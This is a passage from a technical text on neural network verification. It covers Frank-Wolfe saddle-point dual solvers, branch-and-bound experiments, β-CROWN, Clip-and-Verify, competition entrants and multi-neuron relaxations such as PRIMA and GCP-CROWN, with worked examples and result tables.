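Once the totals are up to date, computing the bound takes about as much work as one backward pass through the network. Updating the totals is harder, because a supergradient step can change all 2ᵈ multipliers of a neuron at once, and adding up the changes would take exponential time. The solver therefore uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which changes only a few multipliers per update.

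### Frank-Wolfe, for one player and for two

The proximal solver for Lagrangian Decomposition uses Frank-Wolfe, also called the conditional gradient method, for its inner problem. At each step, the method finds a point s that minimises a linear approximation of the objective over a bounded convex set. It then moves from the current point w to (1 − γ)w + γs, for a step size γ between 0 and 1, so it needs no projection back onto the set. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give 2/(k + 1) as the default step size at iteration k. If the set is a polytope, s can always be chosen to be a vertex. A method that starts at a vertex and chooses s this way reaches, after t steps, a weighted average of at most t + 1 vertices. Jaggi (2013) proved in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe* that this sparsity is the best possible in the worst case.

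The dual problem maximises, over the multipliers, the minimum over the network's variables. Its solution is a saddle point, where changing only the multipliers can't raise the objective and changing only the network's variables can't lower it. De Palma and colleagues adopted a version of Frank-Wolfe for such problems that Gidel, Jebara and Lacoste-Julien (2016) studied in *Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems*. At each step, the algorithm finds the best vertex for the multipliers given the current network variables, and the best vertex for the network variables given the current multipliers. It then moves both towards their vertices with the same step size. The step size follows a fixed schedule because an earlier result by Hammond, which Gidel and colleagues cite, shows that choosing it by line search can prevent convergence.

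### Capping the prices

Frank-Wolfe requires a bounded set, since a linear function may have no optimum on an unbounded one. The network's variables all have finite ranges, but a multiplier can be arbitrarily large. De Palma and colleagues therefore cap each neuron's λ, the multiplier on y ≥ v, and cap the total Σ_I β_I at μ.

Every multiplier within the caps still gives a valid bound, but a cap that is too low can exclude the best ones. In the running example, the best bound under a cap μ is

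min(μ, 1) − 0.75.

This is the interval bound when μ = 0, only matches the triangle relaxation when μ = 1/2, and reaches the network's true minimum of 0.25 when μ = 1. If μ is 0.75 or less, the solver cannot prove the property however long it runs.

A binary search could find caps that are large enough, but it might require running the solver to convergence several times. De Palma and colleagues instead take the caps from the multipliers that initialise the solver. If a neuron's initial λ or total is positive, that value becomes the cap. Otherwise, the cap is a small positive constant. They also considered giving every neuron in a layer the layer's largest initial value. This might yield tighter bounds at convergence, but it worked less well within their iteration budgets, probably because higher caps put the vertices further away, so each step overshoots more.

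In the example, the heuristic gives the right answer. Big-M's best multipliers are β₀ = β₁ = 1/2, so the cap is 1, exactly the multiplier that the cut y ≤ x₂ needs. This is partly because, in the last hidden layer, the total multiplier minus λ usually has to offset the neuron's fixed weight in the output, however that total is divided among the constraints. In earlier layers, the amount to offset depends on the multipliers in later layers, which change when the solver uses cuts, so a cap from Big-M can be too low. Stopping the initialisation early can also make the cap too low. If Big-M stops in the example at β₀ = β₁ = 0.35, the cap is 0.7 and the bound can never exceed −0.05.

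### One iteration

Limiting a neuron's total price also gives the set of multipliers a convenient shape. At each of its vertices, either all the β_I are zero, or a single β_I equals μ and the rest are zero. The vertex is therefore sparse, and the separation oracle can find it. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Solve the same inner minimisation as in Active Set, with coefficients computed from λ and the stored totals. This gives the primal vertex.
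2. At the current primal point, call the oracle once for every neuron, and compare the cut it returns with the two Big-M limits. If the point violates the worst of these constraints, put the neuron's whole price μ on it. If it satisfies them all strictly, set every β_I to zero. Set λ to its cap if v ≥ y and to zero otherwise.
3. Compute the four totals for this dual vertex. Each sum over subsets has at most one nonzero term.
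4. Move the primal point, λ and the totals towards their vertices with the same γ. The totals are linear in the multipliers, so averaging the totals is the same as averaging the multipliers.

When it stops, the solver discards the primal point and reports the dual's value at the current multipliers. That value is an anytime bound.

The theory prescribes a step size of 1/(1 + t), where t counts from zero, so the first step has size 1 and discards the starting point. De Palma and colleagues used 1/(t + 10) in their experiments to stay closer to the initialisation. This leaves the starting point with a weight of 9/(T + 9) after T steps, which is about 10% after 80 steps and under 1% after 1,000.

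Suppose the solver starts the running example from Big-M's best multipliers and the triangle relaxation's minimiser, x = (1, 0) with y = z = 1/2. The oracle returns y ≤ x₂, and the dual vertex puts a price of 1 on this cut. The first step has size 1/10, so the cut gets a price of 0.1, each Big-M limit keeps 0.45, and the bound rises from −0.25 to −0.2. If ties go to the upper end of a range, as before, the oracle returns the same cut every time. After T steps the bound is

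−0.25 + T/(2(T + 9)),

which is positive from the tenth step on and approaches 0.25. A first step of size 1 would have reached 0.25 immediately here, but only because the first dual vertex happens to be optimal.

Other variants of Frank-Wolfe converge faster on some problems by also moving away from earlier vertices that turned out to be poor choices. They have to store those vertices, so in the worst case their memory use grows with every iteration, faster than Active Set's. De Palma and colleagues rejected them for this reason, and because they have no better convergence guarantee when the objective is bilinear, as it is here.

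### How slowly it can converge

For a bilinear problem, the step size 1/(1 + t) turns the method into fictitious play, a 1951 algorithm for two-player zero-sum games. In each round, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. The schedule 1/(t + 10) gives the same procedure, except that the starting point counts as nine past moves.

Gidel and colleagues prove that the error falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(p+q−2)), where p and q are the numbers of vertices of the two sets. A box with 1,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ vertices, which makes this rate too slow to guarantee much beyond eventual convergence. They believed the true rate was t^(−1/2) for any realistic way of breaking ties, as Samuel Karlin had conjectured in 1959, and their experiments were consistent with this.

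That conjecture is false. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten actions per player in which the error falls only as t^(−1/3), with no ties after the first move. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2, using (k + 1)² − 5 actions, and checked the construction in the proof assistant Lean. When k = 4, the game has only 20 actions, but reducing the error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

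These games are artificial, and there is no evidence that verification problems resemble them. But the results rule out a general guarantee of fast convergence for this step size, so the argument for using Saddle Point has to rely on bounds measured in experiments.

### Where the solver starts

The solver initializes the multipliers with a run of Big-M or, if there is enough memory, a short run of Active Set. It converts the result into the four totals and can then delete any masks. De Palma and colleagues use the name AS-SP for the version that starts from Active Set.

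The primal point also needs a starting value, because the oracle's choices depend on it. Swapping the order of the minimum and maximum gives a minimisation over the network's variables alone. Here the caps act as penalty weights. Each neuron adds to the objective μ times its worst violation of an upper limit, plus λ's cap times any violation of y ≥ v. The solver runs subgradient descent on this objective and clips each variable to its range. In the experiments, De Palma and colleagues took 100 such steps with only the Big-M limits, which avoids the slower masked passes.

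### Bounds on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The main comparison used the same normally trained CIFAR-10 network, images and hardware as the Active Set tests in the previous section. With only 80 steps, Saddle Point was rarely better than Big-M run for the same time, whereas Active Set clearly was. This is probably because Saddle Point's early averages contain few vertices, and each vertex either puts all of a neuron's dual weight on one constraint or assigns it no weight at all.

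When run for longer, Saddle Point produced tighter bounds on average than Gurobi with one cut per neuron, and still finished sooner. Its bounds varied more from image to image than Active Set's, especially after short runs. On four CPU cores, 1,000 steps of Saddle Point gave roughly the same trade-off between time and tightness as Gurobi.

De Palma and colleagues compared their two solvers at three budgets, matching 600, 1,050 and 1,650 iterations of Active Set with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of Saddle Point, respectively. Active Set gave tighter average bounds at the smaller budgets, and the gap shrank as the budgets grew. AS-SP, which ran 600 iterations of Active Set followed by 3,000 of Saddle Point, gave tighter average bounds than 1,650 iterations of Active Set in the same time. The Active Set run stops at seven cuts per neuron, while the second phase of AS-SP can still choose any cut. AS-SP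 probably also benefits from caps that already reflect some cuts.

AS-SP's advantage did not fully carry over to the adversarially trained network, where the average gap between Saddle Point and Active Set was larger. More iterations narrowed the gap and starting from Active Set narrowed it further, but De Palma and colleagues do not report that AS-SP came out ahead. On the MNIST network trained for verification, both solvers matched or beat Gurobi's one-cut bounds in less time on average.

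### When memory decides

Saddle Point stores y, z, λ and the four totals, or seven numbers per neuron. For the second hidden layer of the network with two layers of 7,000 neurons, that is 49,000 numbers per bound, compared with the 49 million mask entries Active Set stores for each cut. Saddle Point still uses a mask to compute each dual vertex, but it can discard the mask before the next iteration.

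De Palma and colleagues tested this network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel and the settings they had tuned on the smaller network. Active Set, which had room for only one cut per neuron, was competitive in short runs. In longer runs, the single cut limited its bounds, and Saddle Point gave clearly better bounds for the time spent. Saddle Point's bounds were also much tighter than Gurobi's, whether or not Gurobi used a cut, and took a fraction of the time to compute.

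Saddle Point is therefore the better choice when layers are wide and fully connected, memory allows only one or two cuts per neuron, and there is time for many iterations. Large batches also make memory scarce on narrower networks, and De Palma and colleagues suggest the solver for branch and bound when memory is critical. If a GPU can hold several cuts per neuron, Active Set is the safer choice for short runs, and AS-SP is worth trying for long ones.

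## Do tighter bounds shorten a complete proof?

A tighter bound shortens a branch-and-bound proof only if it cuts the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it raises the time spent on each one. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma and colleagues measured both factors by running several bounding methods inside the same branch-and-bound verifier.

### 300 properties on three networks

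The experiment used the Base, Wide and Deep networks from the dual-ascent tests (3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs), again with 100 properties for each and a limit of one hour per property. Each property states that no small change to an image makes the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. Lu and Kumar built the dataset and tuned the size of the allowed change with a Gurobi-based method to reach a set level of difficulty. All 300 properties are true, so no run could end early with a counterexample.

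The verifier used BaBSR to choose which neuron to split, a heuristic that estimates how much each split would help from quick bounds. As in the earlier tests, the dual solvers ran on one GPU and Gurobi on six CPU cores. Each cell below gives the average time per property, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties that timed out.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
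| Decomposition, proximal | 884 s; 82,699; 22% | 568 s; 43,752; 13% | 281 s; 10,763; 5% |
| Big-M | 827 s; 68,582; 19% | 534 s; 35,877; 12% | 253 s; 9,347; 4% |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 s; 9,472; 7% | 170 s; 1,873; 3% | 227 s; 2,302; 2% |
| Gurobi, up to one cut per neuron | 949 s; 1,572; 15% | 762 s; 514; 6% | 800 s; 392; 2% |
| MIP solver with the same family of cuts | 3,228 s; 226; 82% | 2,501 s; 101; 64% | 3,339 s; 435; 91% |
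| ERAN | 806 s; –; 5% | 632 s; –; 9% | 546 s; –; 0% |

On the Base network, Active Set solved about a seventh as many subproblems as Big-M. Dividing time by the number of subproblems gives about 45 milliseconds each for Active Set and 12 for Big-M. Each subproblem therefore took 3.7 times as long, but there were so many fewer that the average proof took half the time. On the Wide network, Active Set solved a nineteenth as many subproblems at six times the time each, and was three times as fast overall. On the Deep network, the extra time per subproblem nearly offset the reduction in subproblems, and Active Set took only 10% less time.

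Most of the gain came from hard properties. If a timeout counts as a full hour, timeouts account for 684 of Big-M's average 827 seconds on the Base network and 252 of Active Set's 422. Each method averaged about three minutes on the properties it solved.

Gurobi's bounds led to far fewer subproblems, but each took about 0.6 seconds on the Base network, 50 times as long as with Big-M. The MIP solver, which runs its own search instead of BaBSR's, needed about 14 seconds per subproblem. A search that times out leaves most of its tree unexplored, so the solver's low subproblem counts do not mean its search trees were small.

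ERAN, a complete verification toolbox, timed out on two fewer properties than Active Set for each of the Base and Deep networks, but on more properties for the Wide network. Its results came from the 2020 verification competition, where it ran on 14 CPU cores, so the times are not directly comparable. De Palma and colleagues note that BaBSR with any of the dual solvers was faster than ERAN on most properties, so ERAN's advantage was limited to a few difficult cases.

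### Choosing between a cheap and a tight bound

Many subproblems need only a loose bound, and a verifier wastes time if it runs Active Set on those. De Palma and colleagues therefore let the verifier choose between two methods, a scheme they call stratified bounding. The rule estimates how large a search tree each method would need below the current subproblem, using three numbers:

- L, the cheap method's lower bound for the parent subproblem, which is negative
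- g, the amount by which the tight method improved on the cheap one at the root of the tree
- i, a moving average of how much the bound has risen with each split.

If the looser, faster method gives a bound of L, and each level of splitting raises it by i, the search needs about −L/i more levels before the bound reaches zero. A complete binary tree of that depth has 2^(−L/i + 1) − 1 subproblems. The tight bound starts higher by g, so its tree has 2^(−(L + g)/i + 1) − 1 subproblems. The verifier divides the first size by the second. If the result exceeds the tight method's running time relative to the faster method's, the verifier uses the tight method for this subproblem and everything below it.

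Suppose L = −2, g = 0.5 and i = 0.25. The looser bound needs eight more levels, or 511 subproblems, and the tight bound needs six, or 127. The ratio is about 4.0, so the verifier switches to the tight method if it takes 3.7 times as long, as Active Set did on the Base network.

If each split raises the bound by 0.5 instead, the trees have 31 and 15 subproblems. The ratio falls to about 2.1, so the verifier keeps the cheap method. It also keeps it when the proof is nearly complete. With L = −0.25 and i = 0.25, the cheap method needs one more split, making three subproblems in total, while the tight method would need only the current one. The ratio is 3, still below 3.7. (The printed formula gives zero for the tight method here, so an implementation has to set a minimum of one.)

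The estimates are rough, since real search trees are not complete and the improvement measured at the root may not hold for later subproblems. Even so, combining Big-M with 100 iterations of Active Set reduced the average time from 422 to 415 seconds on Base, from 170 to 163 on Wide and from 227 to 200 on Deep. The number of subproblems rose slightly on all three networks, because some received only the Big-M bound.

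### Larger budgets for each bound

De Palma and colleagues then ran the tight method for more iterations, still using Big-M for the easier subproblems. The cells have the same format as before.

| Tight method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 415 s; 10,449; 7% | 163 s; 2,402; 3% | 200 s; 2,710; 2% |
| Active Set, 600 iterations | 360 s; 4,806; 6% | 181 s; 1,404; 3% | 148 s; 1,062; 1% |
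| Active Set, 1,650 iterations | 463 s; 7,485; 6% | 286 s; 1,635; 3% | 251 s; 1,119; 1% |
| Saddle Point, 1,000 iterations | 382 s; 5,673; 7% | 417 s; 1,901; 7% | 541 s; 2,552; 7% |
| Saddle Point, 4,000 iterations | 435 s; 4,860; 7% | 403 s; 1,703; 3% | 483 s; 1,444; 4% |

Using 600 iterations instead of 100 shortened the average proof on the Base and Deep networks but lengthened it on Wide. It sped up proofs of the harder properties and slowed down proofs of the easier ones. It also reduced ERAN's advantage in timeouts to one property on each of Base and Deep.

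On every network, the average time was longer with 1,650 iterations than with 100. The search also visited more subproblems with 1,650 iterations than with 600, although the bounds were tighter. This is probably because the switching rule requires a greater reduction in tree size before switching to a slower method, so Big-M was used for more of the search.

Saddle Point was competitive on the Base network but much slower than Active Set on the other two. In the tests on single bounding problems, 1,650 iterations of Active Set and 4,000 of Saddle Point gave some of the best bounds, but those tests do not predict which setting will finish a complete proof fastest.

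### BaDNB: a looser relaxation with better splits

The number of subproblems also depends on which neurons the verifier splits. In their paper on Lagrangian decomposition, De Palma and colleagues built a complete verifier called BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), which keeps the ordinary triangle relaxation. It solves several hundred bounding problems at once on a single GPU and uses a new branching rule, Filtered Smart Branching (FSB):

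1. Rank the unstable neurons by BaBSR's quick score and keep a shortlist.
2. For each neuron on the shortlist, try the split and compute fast dual bounds for the two branches.
3. Split the neuron with the best result.

BaDNB cut average verification times by up to a factor of 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers. This speedup reflects the whole system, including the parallel solver, and not just branching. But it shows that a verifier can become much faster without a tighter relaxation than the triangle. FSB also performed about as well as a branching rule learned by a neural network, without the long training that rule needs.

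FSB has since become the standard branching heuristic in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* by trying two levels of splits before choosing. Because this takes much longer than FSB, they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems. They tested it in α,β-CROWN and in Marabou, a CPU-based verifier, and solved up to 57% more instances.

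### β-CROWN: including the splits in bound propagation

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, also keeps each subproblem cheap. It takes account of the condition v ≤ 0 or v ≥ 0 that each split adds, which α-CROWN ignores. As Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain, β-CROWN puts a multiplier β ≥ 0 on each split condition and optimises these multipliers together with the slopes α.

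This changes one step of the backward recursion. Let c be the coefficient of a split neuron's output. In ordinary bound propagation, the coefficient of its pre-activation v becomes 0 if the neuron is off and c if it is on. β-CROWN changes these as follows:

- If the split fixes the neuron as off, the condition v ≤ 0 adds βv to the objective, so the coefficient becomes β.
- If it fixes the neuron as on, the condition −v ≤ 0 adds −βv, so the coefficient becomes c − β.

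The recursion then continues as before.

In Xu and colleagues' example of two identical neurons, α-CROWN minimised −x for x between −1 and 1 and returned −1, although the exact answer was 0. With a multiplier β₁ on the neuron that is off and β₂ on the one that is on, the function to minimise becomes

(β₁ − 1 − β₂)x.

At β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, the coefficient is 0 and so is the bound, which is exact. A solver that stops at β₁ = 0.5 still gets a valid bound of −0.5.

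Each split adds only one number, a multiplier, to the optimisation, whereas Active Set stores a mask over a neuron's inputs for every cut. The multipliers also make it possible to detect a branch that contains no valid input, because the best dual bound for such a branch is infinite.

### Clip-and-Verify: tightening intermediate bounds within subproblems

β-CROWN could in principle also improve the intermediate bounds in every subproblem, but hidden neurons usually outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude. For this reason, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, existing implementations compute the intermediate bounds once at the start and then optimise only the final bound. A subproblem far down the tree therefore still uses triangles that were built for the whole input set.

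Zhou and colleagues tighten these bounds with linear inequalities that bound propagation has already produced. When the verifier splits the input region, the inequality comes from the output's lower bound, a linear function of the input that never exceeds the output. The property is already proved wherever this function is positive, so the verifier only needs to search where it is zero or negative. When the verifier splits neurons instead, the inequality comes from the split. For example, if the split fixes a neuron as on, a linear upper bound on its pre-activation must be at least zero.

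The method uses these inequalities in two ways. The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box containing all of its points that satisfy an inequality. A closed-form formula gives the new limits, and the verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds over the smaller box. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for rerunning bound propagation.

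In the running example, where y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and p = 0.25 + x₂ − y, bound propagation gives the linear lower bound 0.25 + (x₂ − x₁)/2, whose minimum is −0.25. Relaxed clipping can prove the property without a split:

1. The linear bound is positive wherever x₁ − x₂ < 0.5, so only inputs with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 remain. The smallest box around them has x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5.
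2. Over this box, the pre-activation ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of −1 to 1. The smaller triangle gives the linear bound 0.5 + (x₂ − x₁)/2, whose minimum is 0.
3. The only input where this new bound is not positive is (1, 0). The box shrinks to that point, where p = 0.25.

Complete clipping uses the inequality directly instead of replacing the remaining region with a box. To tighten a neuron's bound, it assigns the inequality a multiplier and optimises a piecewise linear function of that multiplier. Sorting the points where the slope changes gives the exact solution in O(n log n) time for n inputs. With several inequalities, it optimises one multiplier at a time.

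A second neuron has pre-activation x₂ − x₁ + 0.3. Over the box from step 1, its upper limit is 0.3, so it counts as unstable. Complete clipping uses the region x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 itself, where the upper limit is −0.2, and so proves that the neuron is off.

This part of the method is again a dual solver for many small linear programs. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, one round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi, even when limited to ten simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds to compute similarly accurate bounds. On large networks, the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons that seem likely to affect the output most.

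The following results cover three competition benchmarks on which the verifier splits the input region: a stability proof for a neural controller (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu), and networks used in computer systems (nn4sys). Each cell gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the instances verified. The relaxed version here splits each region before clipping it, which further reduced the number of subproblems.

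| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million; 115 s | 66.4 million; 98 s | 5.3 million; 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million; 281 s | 2.6 million; 150 s | 1.5 million; 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million; 1,581 s | 2.3 million; 1,166 s | 2.1 million; 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always gave the fewest subproblems, but it was the fastest method only on lsnc. On nn4sys, it removed few subproblems that relaxed clipping had not, and it took more than twice as long. The times without clipping may come from the 2024 competition's hardware, so the comparison between the two kinds of clipping is more reliable.

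On harder control problems, the additional work was needed. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping. It took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 with complete clipping. When the region to verify was larger, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. Clipping raised the number of properties that β-CROWN verified from 119 to 126 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. It also raised the totals for BICCOS, a method that adds cuts to bound propagation, from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. At most 168 of the CIFAR-100 properties and 157 of the TinyImageNet properties could be true, so many on CIFAR-100 remained undecided.

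Davis and colleagues point out that tightening intermediate bounds can also loosen a CROWN bound. Suppose we want a lower bound on a neuron y = max(0, v), where v has an upper limit of 1. If v's lower limit is −1.1, CROWN uses the line y ≥ 0 and gives a bound of 0. If a tighter calculation raises the lower limit to −0.9, CROWN switches to y ≥ v and the bound drops to −0.9. Optimising the slope restores the better line here, but a verifier that takes only a few gradient steps per subproblem may not reach it.

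### What the leading competition entrants use

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. It bounds subproblems by propagation with optimised α and β, adds cuts with GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list Clip-and-Verify as that year's addition. The table shows the six highest-placed tools of 2026, with methods as their developers describe them in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues.

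| Tool | 2025 place | 2026 place | Main bounding methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Bound propagation with α, β and cuts |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | Bound propagation with tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Bounds by abstraction, with Gurobi for linear programs |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | Star sets |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | Zonotopes, in GPU batches |

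A zonotope is a box that has been linearly transformed and shifted, so a verifier can pass it through an affine layer exactly. A star set also allows linear constraints on the points of the original box, so it can be tighter, but computing its exact bounds usually requires solving linear programs. NeuralSAT combines its bounds with a technique from satisfiability solvers that records each failed combination of neuron phases so that the search doesn't repeat it.

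None of the 2026 descriptions mentions Active Set or Saddle Point. The top eight tools all ran on machines with a GPU, although NNV used the GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees.

The rules give 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer, with no bonus for speed. A tool therefore gains points from a tighter bound only if the bound lets it decide an instance before the time limit. A tool's ranking also depends on how many kinds of network it can handle.

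SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, shows roughly how far bound propagation gets without branching. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It ran without a GPU and came ninth of 13 in 2026, ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier for ReLU networks. SuperSimple entered all 30 benchmarks and nnenum only 12, so the ranking doesn't show that SuperSimple's bounds are better.

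## Constraints across neurons and cuts inside bound propagation

Single-neuron cuts use all the information about one neuron over a box of inputs, but they ignore dependencies between neurons, so the relaxation allows combinations of values that the network cannot produce. Linear constraints that link several neurons can exclude those combinations. The first such methods computed the constraints geometrically and passed them to an LP solver. Later methods take the constraints from a mixed-integer solver or from branches that the search has already closed, and give each constraint a multiplier inside bound propagation.

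### What separate hulls miss

A network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x). For every input, y₁ − y₂ = x, so the output p = 0.25 + x − y₁ + y₂ is always 0.25, and the property p > 0 holds.

The triangle relaxation cannot prove this because at x = 0 it allows y₁ = 1/2 and y₂ = 0, which gives p = −0.25. Better intermediate bounds would not help, since the range from −1 to 1 is already exact for both pre-activations. Single-neuron cuts would not help either, since each neuron has only one input, so its triangle is already its convex hull.

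The bound is loose because the two triangles use different averages. Averaging the network's behaviour at x = −1 and x = 1 gives y₁ = 1/2 at x = 0, but it also gives y₂ = 1/2, not 0. A joint relaxation has to use one average for both neurons. The possible points (x, y₁, y₂) form two line segments, from (−1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0) and from there to (1, 1, 0). Their convex hull is a flat triangle with those three corners, and every point in it satisfies y₁ − y₂ = x. Adding the cut y₁ − y₂ ≤ x to the separate triangles raises the bound from −0.25 to 0.25, the true minimum.

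### kPoly and PRIMA: joint constraints for small groups

kPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, computes joint constraints for groups of k neurons in the same layer:

1. Bound the group's pre-activations together. For every way of giving each one a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, except all zeros, compute an upper limit on the weighted sum. These 3ᵏ − 1 limits define a polytope.
2. Cut the polytope into up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of phases. Within a piece, every ReLU in the group is linear.
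3. Add the neurons' outputs to each piece and compute the convex hull of all the pieces. Its sides are the joint constraints.
4. Add these constraints to the linear program.

In the two-neuron example, step 1 bounds v₁ + v₂ above and below by 0, so v₂ = −v₁. The pieces with one neuron on and the other off are the two line segments above, and step 3 returns the flat triangle.

The joint relaxation is tighter than separate relaxations only if the polytope from step 1 captures how the pre-activations vary together. If step 1 gave only separate ranges for v₁ and v₂, the polytope would be a box, and the joint hull over a box is the product of the two triangle relaxations.

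The work grows quickly with the group size k. The hull has 2k dimensions, and the number of limits rises from 8 for a pair of neurons to 26 for a group of three and 242 for a group of five. A layer of 100 unstable neurons also contains 161,700 possible groups of three, so a verifier has to choose among them.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) replaces the exact hull computation with faster approximations, which are sound as long as they contain the exact hull. It also handles activations other than ReLU. PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

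Branching on a looser relaxation can verify more images than a tighter relaxation of this kind. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) lists results for both on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the larger CNN-B-Adv, PRIMA verified 38% of the images at 344 seconds per image, while β-CROWN, which branches but uses only the triangle relaxation, verified 46.5% at 32 seconds. On the smaller CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN verified 44% and PRIMA 41.5%, in similar times. MN-BaB (2022), which combines PRIMA's constraints with branch and bound, verified 42.5% on CNN-A-Adv at about 68 seconds per image, compared with 6 for β-CROWN.

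### Proven limits of joint relaxations

Larger groups give tighter relaxations, but whether large enough groups would make branching unnecessary depends partly on whether one may choose the network. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) covers piecewise linear functions of one variable. A relaxation can express such a function if some network computes it and the relaxation is exact on that network. The triangle relaxation can express all the convex functions in this class, while multi-neuron relaxations can express the whole class with only a single layer.

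For a given network, the answer is negative. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, even if they capture a fixed number of neurons and layers as tightly as possible. They call this a universal convex barrier. (The convex hull of the whole network, output included, would give the exact minimum, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.)

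Mao and colleagues also give two ways past the barrier. The first is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, though this cannot make single-neuron relaxations complete. The second is to divide the input set into convex polytopes, as branch and bound does, and single-neuron relaxations need more polytopes than relaxations with joint constraints. Because verification is NP-hard, either designing the extra neurons or computing their joint constraints must sometimes be hard, unless P = NP. In practice, joint constraints therefore reduce branching but do not replace it.

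### GCP-CROWN: a multiplier for any linear cut

kPoly's constraints stay within one layer. Mixed-integer solvers routinely produce cuts that link neurons in several layers, and these cuts usually involve the Big-M variable z, which records whether a neuron is on. Ordinary bound propagation has no such variable. Zhang and colleagues extended it to accept any linear cut, and named the result GCP-CROWN.

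Write a cut as

a·v + g·y + q·z ≤ d,

where v, y and z contain the pre-activations, post-activations and phase indicators of all layers, and a, g and q are the cut's coefficients. With a price β ≥ 0 on the cut, the verifier minimises

p + β(a·v + g·y + q·z − d).

By weak duality, the minimum is a valid lower bound for every β ≥ 0. The backward recursion can go layer by layer even when the cut spans the network, because it adds each term of the cut to the sum when it reaches that term's neuron. For one neuron, let c be the coefficient of y that comes from the later layers, and let a, g and q now stand for the cut's coefficients on that neuron alone.

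1. Add the cut's term in y, which gives c′ = c + βg.
2. Pass c′ back through the ReLU as in ordinary bound propagation, with one exception. If the neuron is unstable and c′ is negative, the coefficient of v is −π, with π as derived below.
3. Add the cut's term in v, which is βa.
4. Continue to the previous layer as usual. At the end, subtract βd from the bound.

The number π comes from the two Big-M upper limits on an unstable neuron, y ≤ uz and y ≤ v − l(1 − z). Put a price γ on the first and π on the second. The two prices must add up to |c′| so that y cancels. What remains is

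−πv + πl + (βq − uγ − lπ)z.

Since z lies between 0 and 1, the last term contributes either zero or its coefficient, whichever is lower. The constant part is highest when that coefficient is zero, which requires

π = (u|c′| − βq)/(u − l).

If this value is below 0 or above |c′|, the verifier uses the nearer end of that range. When the cut does not involve z, the formula reduces to u|c′|/(u − l), which is the triangle's ordinary upper side. An unstable neuron with c′ ≥ 0 has no upper limit in play, so its indicator just adds min(0, βq). (The theorem as Zhang and colleagues print it has a plus sign before βq. Their own lemma gives a minus, and so does the derivation here.)

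The verifier tunes β together with the slopes α by gradient ascent, for 20 steps in the experiments. At β = 0 the recursion is ordinary bound propagation. If the only "cuts" are the split conditions v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0, the recursion is β-CROWN. Even with the best α and β, the bound may still be lower than the linear program's minimum, because the formula for π leaves out how π affects earlier layers.

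In the two-neuron example, the cut is y₁ − y₂ − v₁ ≤ 0. For β between 0 and 1, step 1 changes the coefficients of y₁ and y₂ from −1 and 1 to −(1 − β) and 1 − β. Completing the recursion gives the bound

0.25 − (1 − β)(1/2 + |α − 1/2|),

where α is the lower slope of y₂. With α = 1/2, the bound is −0.25 + β/2, so the proof succeeds as soon as β exceeds 1/2. With α = 1, which is CROWN's usual choice here, β has to exceed 3/4. At β = 1 the bound is 0.25 for every α.

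### Cuts from a mixed-integer solver

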